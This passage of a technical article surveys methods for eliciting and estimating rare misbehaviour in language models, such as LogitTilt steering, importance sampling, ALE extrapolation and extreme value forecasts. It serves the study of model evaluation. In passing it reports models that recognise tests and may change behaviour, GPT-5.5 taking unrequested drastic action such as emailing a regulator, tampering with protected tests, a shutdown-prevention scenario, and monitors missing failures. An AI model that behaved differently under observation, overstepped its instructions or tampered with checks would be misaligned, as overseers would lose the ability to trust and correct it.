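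None of the three measures is a rate. Over a reply of 250 tokens, the maximum length in these audits, the two geometric means give

250 × ln 0.371 ≈ −248 nats for LogitTilt, and

250 × ln 0.275 ≈ −323 nats for best-of-N.

A typical LogitTilt reply is thus more than 10³² times as probable as a typical plain one, yet the model actually writes the plain ones. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that shows it, and the number of such replies can't be worked out from these figures. If 10¹⁰⁰ different replies showed the behaviour at −248 nats each, it would occur about once in 50 million replies, and if 10¹⁰⁶ did, about once in 50.

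Skapars and Manino also scored each model's WILT transcripts under the other three models. Qwen's transcripts had a geometric mean of 42% under Qwen itself and between 12% and 19% under the others, so the text is specific to the model that produced it. But this is weak evidence against the objection. The model uses the same weights when prompted, so fully prompted replies would probably show the same pattern.

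### The effect of sharpening

LogitTilt's text is more probable than plain samples partly because tilting also acts like a lower temperature. At β = 1.5, a choice between two tokens that is 60–40 in both contexts becomes 73–27.

As a control, Skapars and Manino raised the sampling temperature to offset this effect. Behaviour presence fell only from 99.5% to 97.6%. The arithmetic mean returned to 51.6%, almost exactly its level for plain samples. The geometric mean fell from 37.1% to 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for plain samples. Sharpening therefore explains nearly all of the gain in the arithmetic mean and more than half of the gain in the geometric mean, but very little of the behaviour presence.

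The control does not remove the prompt's influence. When β = 1.5 and the sharpening is fully cancelled, each token's probability is proportional to p(v)^0.4 × q(v)^0.6, so the prompted context has more weight than the real conversation. In the earlier example about bread, this would raise "goblins" from 0.5% to about 10%.

### How many plain samples reach the same score

The best evidence against the objection comes from unsteered samples. Skapars and Manino tested Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B for political bias, self-harm encouragement and strategic deception, giving six pairs of model and behaviour. For each of 100 scenarios, they drew one plain reply and one LogitTilt reply to the same message from the auditor. They then kept drawing plain replies, scored each scenario by its best plain reply so far, and counted the draws needed for the average score across scenarios to match that of a single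 LogitTilt reply.

Plain sampling reached the same level of misbehaviour as LogitTilt for all six pairs, after 11 to 898 draws (median 48.5). If the behaviour had come only from the prompt, plain sampling should not have reached that level. So for these six pairs, LogitTilt seems to need far fewer samples to reach a level of misbehaviour that the unmodified model also reaches.

But the two methods reached that level with different replies. LogitTilt gave the high-scoring plain replies no higher probability than it gave earlier plain samples. It had made only some failures more likely. LogitTilt's replies varied about as much between scenarios as the plain ones, so it was not repeating a single stock reply, but its replies within each scenario may still have been similar.

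The draw counts are also hard to predict from the scores. On Qwen, LogitTilt scored 48 points higher than a single plain reply for political bias and 44 points higher for self-harm, but plain sampling took 63 draws to match it on political bias and 898 on self-harm. A single plain reply had about the same political-bias score on Qwen (28%) and Gemma (27%), but matching LogitTilt took 63 draws on Qwen and 491 on Gemma.

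The number of draws also doesn't determine the failure rate. Suppose LogitTilt succeeds in 60% of scenarios and plain sampling needs 898 draws to match it. If every scenario is equally hard, the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 plain replies. If the rate is 5% in half the scenarios and about 1 in 4,000 in the other half, plain sampling still needs 898 draws, but the average failure rate is 25 times as high.

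As in the repeated-sampling experiment, judge errors could make plain sampling look more successful than it is. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 1,000, 898 draws would produce at least one false hit in 59% of scenarios.

The comparison also left out goblin fixation, where the objection is strongest. This kind of check is practical only for behaviours that plain sampling can find. If a behaviour occurs once in a million replies, an auditor would have LogitTilt's transcripts but no practical way to check whether plain sampling would eventually produce similar ones.

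### Choosing among finished rounds

Most of the published LogitTilt scores are for one transcript chosen from five rounds per scenario. To choose it, Skapars and Manino rescaled the behaviour scores and average token probabilities from 0 to 1 within each scenario, took a weighted sum of the two, and kept the round with the highest total. They used the same weight for all 100 scenarios, the one that gave the most behaviour while keeping the average probability at or above that of best-of-N.

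So the selection rule guarantees that LogitTilt's text is, on average, at least as probable as best-of-N's, if some weight allows it. The experimental finding is that much of the behaviour remained under this rule. The rule applies only to the average over scenarios, so a very predictable transcript in one scenario can offset an implausible one in another.

Keeping the best of eight plain conversations more than doubled the self-harm score, so selection has a large effect even without steering. Anthropic instead reports its own BLOOM results as the share of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10, which doesn't depend on picking the best attempt. That share still describes behaviour in generated scenarios rather than in real use.

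Picking the worst behaviour can also make an audit less realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave Petri 235 turns per audit instead of 30, spread over several branches, and selected the branch with the most concerning behaviour. These branches were more concerning but far less realistic than audits that used a similar amount of compute to improve realism. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which may explain part of the difference.

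### Dependence on the judge

Skapars and Manino measured agreement between the Gemma judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.95 when Gemma had written the scenarios and user messages, and 0.90 when Claude had. LogitTilt's behaviour presence fell from 99.5% to 89.6% when Claude did both the writing and the judging, a real drop but too small to change the main result.

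However, two language models with the same rubric can make the same mistake, and the rubric may count outputs that a developer would not. In one scenario for racial bias, a theatre student rehearsing a play about the Jim Crow era asks for a speech by a 1950 politician who opposes integration. Under WILT, all four models scored 90% or 100%. Any model that did this task well would write racist arguments, so a high score here is poor evidence of bias. Steering did not cause these scores, since the user asked for the speech.

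### Contrived scenarios and recognised tests

The plausibility measures show how well a reply fits a given conversation, but a language model invented the scenario, and a user might never start a conversation like it. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that some of their scenarios are artificial and that a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

Current models recognise tests easily. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, accounted for much of this difference.

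The models in the LogitTilt audits are much smaller, but they may still recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that tests can be distinguished from real prompts using the internal activations of every model it examined, whatever the size. However, tests and real prompts differ in style, so the activations might reflect the style without the model treating the prompt as a test. What a model says about being tested is no better a guide. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts such remarks but warns that their absence is not evidence that the model is unaware.

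Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean the judge cannot tell them apart. Ordinary Petri audits of coding tasks scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the rate to 32.8%.

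These resources barely raised the win rate of a scenario in which the target model could prevent its own shutdown. The rate stayed near zero until Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the resources then raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations when they involved harmful requests. If the target model has the same bias, it will sometimes suspect a test in deployment too, so how it behaves when suspicious is part of its real behaviour.

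LogitTilt's audits are chats, which have proved harder to make realistic than coding tasks. In the companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, the auditor could call on a model that imitates real users' messages. This raised the win rate for the first message from 23% to 47%, but not for whole transcripts. The judge's reasoning still cited the harmful subject matter and an overly neat storyline. The rewriting rounds in WILT could make this worse, since the auditor commits to a strategy for the whole conversation.

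Starting from real conversations works better. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue them as the user. These audits had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits written from scratch. An auditor could begin a LogitTilt audit the same way, and Skapars and Manino suggest using real user inputs.

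Making an audit more realistic can make a model look better or worse, or make no significant difference. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests it had been told to leave alone. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that more realistic audits raised the concern scores of three models and lowered that of GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to contact. The realistic audits never produced that combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along with harm that was stated openly in the ordinary audits, but was more willing to do so when the harm was part of routine work.

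### Settings that differ from deployment

Skapars and Manino sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Many services use other settings, and a reply that is plausible at a temperature of 1 may be much rarer under those. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90% and the reply includes a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead, the lowest the floor allows. The most likely token is then 9,000 times as likely as the rarer one. At a temperature of 0.7 it is about 450,000 times as likely, and nucleus sampling at 95% would exclude the rarer token. An auditor who knows the deployed settings can check for this by recalculating every token's probability under them.

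Even developers get these settings wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live service, and suspect the sampling software in particular. With a perfectly matched environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. A live service may also have filters that block some of the model's failures before users see them.

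### Uses of an elicited transcript

An elicited transcript is most useful for diagnosis. The auditor can cut the reply at successive points and let the unmodified model continue from each one. If the model returns to a normal answer after the first sentence but continues the behaviour after the second, the second sentence contains the step to investigate. The auditor can also delete part of the user's message and check whether the reply becomes less probable. Both tests need only next-token access, and both can show that a reply depended on steering throughout.

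Developers can also train a model against such transcripts, but LogitTilt and plain sampling found different failures, so training only on LogitTilt's could leave the others in place. Elicited transcripts also provide otherwise scarce test cases for monitors, the programs that check a deployed model for misbehaviour, but a monitor that catches nearly all the elicited failures may miss a larger share of the spontaneous ones.

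A transcript doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs or whether one model is more prone to it than another. Estimating the frequency requires unsteered samples or a correction for the steering. Llama's goblin tribe transcript would be a good test case for a monitor that looks for goblins, but it gives Llama's developer no reason to retrain the model.

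## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs

Counting the failures in N unsteered rollouts gives an estimate of the failure rate p with a relative error of about 1/√(Np). If there are no failures, the count gives only an upper limit. After 2,000 rollouts without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.15%, but the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

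Published evaluations often report such zeros. Reichherzer and colleagues cite one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts, which is still consistent with a rate of about 1 in 900. Zeros can also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, and 2,000 rollouts typically contained no failures before or after the fine-tuning. It took about 350,000 rollouts to show, by counting failures alone, that the fine-tuning had helped.

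Methods that need less compute sample where failures are common, then estimate the failure rate under the unmodified distribution by reweighting the samples or extrapolating a trend.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a proposal q in place of the target model's distribution p. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by q(y) gives

P(B) = Σ p(y) J(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × J(y),

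where J(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from q. The auditor therefore draws N replies from q, gives each failure the weight w = p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights and divides by N. Averaged over many repetitions, the result equals P(B) exactly, provided that q can produce every failing reply that p can. Next-token access is enough to calculate the weights, because both probabilities are products of token probabilities that the auditor can read or has set.

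Suppose 500 samples from a proposal include 100 failures whose weights average 0.0005. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of seeing any failures in 500 plain rollouts. If all 100 weights were equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate, and plain counting would need about 1.25 million rollouts to match it.

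In practice, the weights are unequal, which makes the estimate less precise. If one of the 100 failures had half of the total weight, the effective sample size would be only about four, meaning the estimate would be about as precise as one from four equally weighted failures. The ideal sampler would give every failure the same weight, P(B), so a single sample would be enough to find the rate.

Reweighting also magnifies the judge's mistakes. In the example, the proposal produces non-failures 80% of the time and the target model produces them almost always, so their average weight is about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of these replies as a failure, that mistake adds about 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. An auditor should therefore read the flagged replies with the largest weights before trusting the estimate.

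### Long replies and impossible replies

A reply's log weight is a sum over its tokens, so the weights become more unequal as replies get longer. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount to the log weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 20 tokens, the log weights have a standard deviation of 1.3, and 100 failures are worth about 17 equally weighted ones. After 200 tokens, the standard deviation is 4.2, and the median failure has about 1/8,000 of the average weight. Most of the average then comes from replies so rare under the proposal that a sample of ordinary size probably contains none. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is usually much too low and occasionally much too high.

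Reichherzer and colleagues observed such a collapse even with replies of at most 48 tokens. For one of the 35 rates they estimated, a single piece of code supplied 99.1% of the estimate. When they moved the proposal a little further from the target model, a new batch of 1,024 rollouts did not contain that code, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The median error across the 35 rates was still only a factor of 1.33.

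If the proposal makes some failing replies impossible, more sampling cannot correct the estimate. It converges to P(B) minus the probability of those replies, so it is always biased downwards. Top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and LogitTilt's naturalness floor can all have this effect when the auditor applies them only to the proposal. If the tokens below a floor have a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, about 71% of 250-token replies from the target model will contain at least one of them. If failures contain them equally often, the estimate will converge to about 29% of the true rate.

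This is a serious problem for reweighting LogitTilt's published transcripts. Its floor is 1 in 10,000, but typical unsteered transcripts in the same audits contained a token with a probability of around 1 in 5.6 million. Nearly all such transcripts would have zero probability in the reweighted estimate. An auditor who wants to estimate a rate should remove the floor, or at least sample some unsteered replies and check how many of them the proposal could have produced. If the deployed service uses top-k sampling, the same cut should be applied to both distributions and causes no bias.

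### A proposal tuned for estimation

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 requests and five models from their repeated-sampling experiment. Their proposal has three settings:

1. The steering strength determines how much of an internal direction linked to refusal they remove from the model's activations.
2. The mixing share determines how far they average the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target model's. Any share above zero keeps every token that the target model could write possible.
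3. The switching point is the number of tokens after which the target model writes the rest of the reply.

Switching matters most for long replies. After the switch, each token has the same probability under both distributions, so the weight stops changing. In the example above, switching after 20 tokens would leave the weights of 200-token replies no more unequal than those of 20-token replies.

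Stronger steering produces more failures but makes their weights less equal. To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to look for the proposal closest to the ideal sampler in KL divergence. They drew pilot replies under randomly chosen settings and reweighted the failures to represent the target model's own. They then chose the settings that gave those reweighted failures the highest average log-probability, which let them compare many settings on the same pilot replies. They ran the method on 10% of the requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them.

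On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They also measured sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

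The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with counts from 10,000 plain rollouts per request. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many rollouts contain one failure on average, and a single failure is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. They excluded requests with no failures from the comparison, and some of their estimates are below 1 in a billion, which is far too low to check directly.

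A test on paraphrased requests provides some independent support for the estimates. For each request, Angell and colleagues took the paraphrase with the highest estimated failure rate and drew 100 replies to it by ordinary sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these paraphrases produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 11% of the original requests. The estimates were therefore useful for finding riskier wordings, although this does not show that each estimated rate was accurate.

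Liu and colleagues got less accurate results when they compared the method with their own. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate, the method gave an average rate of 2.1% for requests about hate and harassment, compared with 3.8% from direct counting. For requests about illegal goods, it gave 0.57%, compared with 0.25%. On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, with 14,336 samples per estimate, the average over 40 runs was about a third too high. The spread between those runs was more than twice the average, so a single run would have been unreliable.

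### Estimation with next-token access alone

Only the steering in this procedure requires access to the model's internals. The weights, mixing, switching and choice of settings all use token probabilities. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to build a proposal, and suggest that future work could build one from prefills and output logits alone. LogitTilt without its floor could be such a proposal, with β in place of the steering strength, but it is not known whether its weights would be equal enough for a useful estimate.

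A prefill can also give a lower bound on the rate. The auditor reads the target model's probability for the prefill, lets the unmodified model finish the reply many times, and multiplies the share of failures by that probability. In the earlier goblin example, the model begins with "Imagine" 1% of the time and mentions a goblin in 9% of those replies, which gives a lower bound of 0.09%, compared with a true rate of 0.1%. Adding the results for other, non-overlapping openings brings the bound closer to the true rate. The method works well only if the auditor can guess how most failures begin.

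The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues groups and resamples unfinished replies. It needs no proposal distribution because the target model generates every token. Its estimate of the failure rate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail.

The more efficient version of this method needs internal representations. The version that groups replies only by the judge's score did worse than plain sampling on the story model, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was about as accurate as the steered proposal. There, the score-only version estimated a rate of 1.8% for disinformation, compared with a direct count of 2.6%, and 0.40% for illegal goods, compared with a direct count of 0.25%.

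The weighted ensemble is also more accurate when the auditor changes the definition of a failure after collecting samples. A proposal built for one definition may rarely produce replies that count as failures only under a broader one. Liu and colleagues collected stories using a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and re-estimated the rate from the same stories. The true rate rose from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The steered proposal gave an estimate of 0.012%, while the weighted ensemble with only the judge's score gave 0.033%.

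The Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues also works without access to the model's internals. Its weights depend only on the judge's score and on an unknown normalising constant for each strength of tilting. Dorman and colleagues estimate these constants together from batches with different strengths and overlapping scores. If the batches' scores do not overlap, an auditor cannot reliably connect the rarest scores to the common ones.

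### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, which dates from May 2026, uses a second version of the model in which the failure is common. At each token, the auditor mixes the logits of the two versions,

mixed logit = α × target logit + (1 − α) × less safe logit,

and samples from the result. An α of 1 gives the target model and an α of 0 gives the less safe one. The auditor measures the failure rate at several values of α, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 20% at α = 0.4 and 2% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold for each step of 0.2, and the estimate for the target model is 0.02%.

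The method saves rollouts by using only a few to find a starting point. In the original test, the search began at α = 0.95 and moved towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of the ten failed. The fit then started from that point and moved back towards the target model, with up to 100 rollouts per step, until no failures appeared.

That test used Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed. It covered harmful requests that Qwen had never complied with in 100 rollouts. The task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never did. Logit path extrapolation matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but the ranking could be correct even if every estimated rate were wrong by a factor of ten.

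It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe copy alone as the proposal. Angell and colleagues use mixing and switching to even out the very unequal weights that such a proposal produces, so the result is weak evidence of how their tuned version would compare.

The straight line is an empirical finding. The log-odds between two tokens at a given point in a reply change linearly with α, but a failure rate sums the probabilities of many replies. The logarithm of a sum need not follow a straight line, even if the logarithm of each term does.

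The line is most likely to bend when the two models fail in different words. Suppose the less safe model mentions goblins in half of its replies, the target model mentions them in one reply in a million, and both mention gremlins in 1 reply in 10,000. Wherever failures are common enough to measure with few samples, nearly all of them are goblins, so extending the line gives an estimate of one in a million. The target model's true failure rate is about 100 times higher, because mentions of gremlins never became more common along the path. Importance sampling with the less safe model as the proposal would have the same problem, since a batch of 1,000 replies would probably contain no gremlins.

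### ALE: one batch instead of several

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), works for failures that fine-tuning has made rarer. It estimates both the failure rate and its trend from one batch of labelled rollouts. The auditor needs next-token access to both versions of the model, from before and after fine-tuning.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B must complete one line of code that compares two secret tokens. The secure answer calls a function that always takes the same time to run. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A simple program detects the insecure test.

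**Amplify.** ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the logits. It uses the amplification formula with the two models swapped,

log p_α(v) = log p_before(v) + α × [log p_before(v) − log p_after(v)] − a normalising term.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the earlier model. Larger values move further from the fine-tuned model and make the failure more common.

In the **Locate** step, the auditor must choose an α at which failures are common but the logarithm of their rate still rises linearly with α. Close to a rate of 100%, the line flattens, and extrapolating from there gives a wrong estimate. To avoid the work of labelling rollouts, ALE uses the KL divergence from the earlier model to find a suitable α. The auditor generates 128 unlabelled rollouts at each of about 13 to 23 values of α and measures the divergence at each.

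The divergence rises as failures become more common and levels off once nearly every reply fails. If amplification changed only how often the model failed, and not the wording of its replies, the plateau would equal −ln P(B) for the earlier model, and the auditor could then convert every divergence into a failure rate. But the wording also changes, so ALE uses the converted rates only to find the range where their logarithm rises steadily. It takes the upper end of that range, which is α = 4.5 in the token-comparison example.

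**Estimate.** At that value of α, the auditor draws 1,024 new rollouts and labels them. In the example, 124 of them fail, a rate of 12%. The slope comes from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing replies, and differentiating its logarithm gives

slope of ln P(α) = average over failures of [slope of ln p_α(y)].

Reichherzer and colleagues call this the failure-conditioned score identity. The slope for one reply is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes the difference in log-probability between the two models, minus the average of that difference over all possible tokens at that point. The auditor has already calculated these numbers to sample the reply.

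Suppose the average slope is 1.5. Moving from α = 4.5 to the earlier model at α = 0 multiplies the rate by exp(−1.5 × 4.5), which reduces it from 12% to about 1 in 7,000. For the fine-tuned model at α = −1, the rate is about 1 in 32,000. An error of only 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate for the fine-tuned model by a factor of 1.7.

The auditor can also get a second estimate by reweighting the same 124 failures with importance sampling. This estimate assumes that the batch contains the kinds of failure that matter, but not that the trend is a straight line. ALE reports the extrapolated estimate and uses the reweighted one as a check.

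### Where extrapolation and reweighting fail

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from one-line completions like the token comparison and 12 from whole functions in CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. ALE's extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate in 37 of the 41 cases, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. In a wider set of 49 one-line rates, 1,024 plain rollouts produced no failures for 30.

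On the one-line completions, the median extrapolated estimate was off by a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling with a proposal chosen by the cross-entropy method was more accurate, at 1.19, but needed about four times as many labelled rollouts. The two methods used a similar total number of rollouts, because ALE generates many that it never labels. Needing fewer labels therefore helps most when judging a reply takes much more work than generating it. For the same number of labels, ALE's single batch was more accurate than a line fitted to four smaller batches on the same path, with a median error of 1.35 against 2.11.

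The whole functions could fail in several ways, and the methods differed much more on them. The table shows six of the 12 results, each as the estimate divided by the direct count, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Coverage, which an auditor would not know in advance, is the share of directly observed failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and training step | Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Reweighting, tuned proposal |
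|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key generation, step 8 | 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Text matching, step 8 | 2.9% | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

Reweighting is more accurate than extrapolation when amplification produces the same failures as the target model. When it does not, reweighting can be wrong by a factor of nearly 80, and extrapolation is usually closer to the true rate. An auditor can therefore treat a large gap between the two estimates as a warning, but can't tell from the gap which estimate is more accurate.

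Some of extrapolation's success at low coverage may be luck. In the file-conversion task, the fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function for loading files, so reversing that training favours the unsafe function. But all the failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe function and mishandled an error. Extrapolation was therefore using the trend in one kind of failure to predict the rate of another. Its prediction was close at step 8 but about eight times too low at step 9.

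The result also depends on where ALE takes its batch. When Reichherzer and colleagues raised α by 1 from the chosen value on the one-line completions, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. They therefore have ALE give no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. They added this rule after one task in which 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed and extrapolation would have overestimated two rates by factors of 11 and 71. Including those two estimates would make the score 37 of 43.

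These tests all used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Longer conversations would allow more varied failures, and the KL divergence would reflect more changes unrelated to those failures. ALE also requires that the fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs. If it did not, reversing the fine-tuning provides no path to a region where failures are common.

### Rarity over inputs

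These estimates concern the share of a model's sampled replies that fail, usually for one fixed prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead estimates the share of random inputs for which a particular token is the model's most probable next token. Each input gives a fixed output, so the randomness comes only from drawing the input. If a model's most probable reply to every prompt is harmless, the corresponding rate for a harmful reply is zero, even if one sampled reply in 10,000 is harmful.

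Wu and Hilton used three small models with one to four layers and eight artificial distributions of inputs, such as random strings of Python tokens. They found each token's true rate by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

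Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, using gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. The other two fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and calculate how much of it lies in the region that produces the token. The importance sampling methods did best. Finding an input that produces the token can be impossible in practice even when the rate is easy to estimate. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input with a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

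*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods and found that their ranking depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises underestimates. The importance sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which removed the zeros but would not be available in a real audit.

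Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches activations in stages and at each stage keeps those closest to producing the target token. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the better of the two earlier distribution-fitting methods on two of the three models and roughly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor might prefer that bias when deciding whether to release a model, but not when comparing two models. All the leading methods in both studies use gradients or activations, so an auditor with only next-token access cannot run them as published.

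### The worst query in a large deployment

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability (the chance that a query gets a bad reply) for a few hundred or a thousand queries, and use these measurements to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of queries.

Their forecast uses a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They transform each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to rarer queries. This means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6, and the forecast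 is 1.6% for 10,000 queries and 8.3% for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

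Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because scoring a sentence takes only one model run. The model could express the same information in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the rate of the behaviour. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword. These forecasts were also accurate, typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities with less compute.

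Angell and colleagues took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, estimated the behaviour's rate for 30% of them, and used the results to predict the worst rates among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put different paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so the held-out queries were not very new. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and neither study tested a forecast against such a change.

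## Comparison with elicitation by fine-tuning

An auditor who can fine-tune a copy of the target model can train it until the behaviour appears under ordinary sampling, without having to steer every token. In theory, this can produce the same distribution as tilting the original model, but training can also introduce a behaviour that the original model did not have.

### Reinforcement learning as a tilt

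In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a judge gives each reply a reward r(y), and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model p, so that the new model q maximises

average reward − λ × KL(q ‖ p).

Here λ (often written β) sets the size of the penalty. The best possible q is

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add to 1. To see why, substitute q* into the quantity to be maximised, which then becomes

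λ ln Z − λ × KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q*.

The optimum is therefore the original model, tilted over whole replies. The Markov chain of Dorman and colleagues samples from the same distribution without training. With a yes-or-no judge, the tilt multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/λ) and keeps the relative probabilities of the replies that show it. As λ approaches 0, q* approaches the ideal sampler. In the earlier example, where goblins appear in 1 reply in 1,000, a λ of 0.145 raises that share to one half. The resulting model is 2.8 nats from the original, the smallest distance possible for that hit rate.

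The trained model still writes one token at a time, so its next-token probabilities have to include the look-ahead:

q*(v | h) = p(v | h) × V(h, v) / V(h).

V is the average of exp(r/λ) over all the ways the original model would finish the text. Training can learn V because the reward for a finished reply raises the probability of every token in it, including the first. With λ at 0.145, a perfectly trained model would begin 45% of its replies with "Imagine", the opening that usually precedes a goblin. LogitTilt, which has to approximate V at each token, began only 1.5% of its replies that way in the same example.

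Taking logarithms shows that ln q* − ln p equals ln V(h, v) − ln V(h). The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is thus the look-ahead that training has stored, and logit difference amplification enlarges it. Proxy-tuning, a method from 2024, transfers it to another model. A trainer fine-tunes a small model, and at every token the sampler adds the difference between the tuned and untuned small models' logits to those of a large model with the same vocabulary. The large model's weights stay unchanged. The weakness is that the small model learned which tokens lead to reward when it writes the rest of the reply, and the large model may continue differently. (The LogitTilt variant that scored below unsteered sampling added a similar difference, but between prompted and unprompted small models.)

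### What training can add

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real run may never reach. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model writes during training. When a behaviour is rare, most batches of rollouts contain no example of it, and a yes-or-no reward then provides no training signal. An auditor could start by training the model on examples found by tilting, but the model would then also learn the distortions in those examples.

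Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search by training the model to imitate demonstrations written by someone else. No penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, and the demonstrations may be texts that the original would never have produced in practice. A few hundred of them can teach a model a new format, fact or habit. The original could in principle produce any text, so eliciting and teaching differ only in degree.

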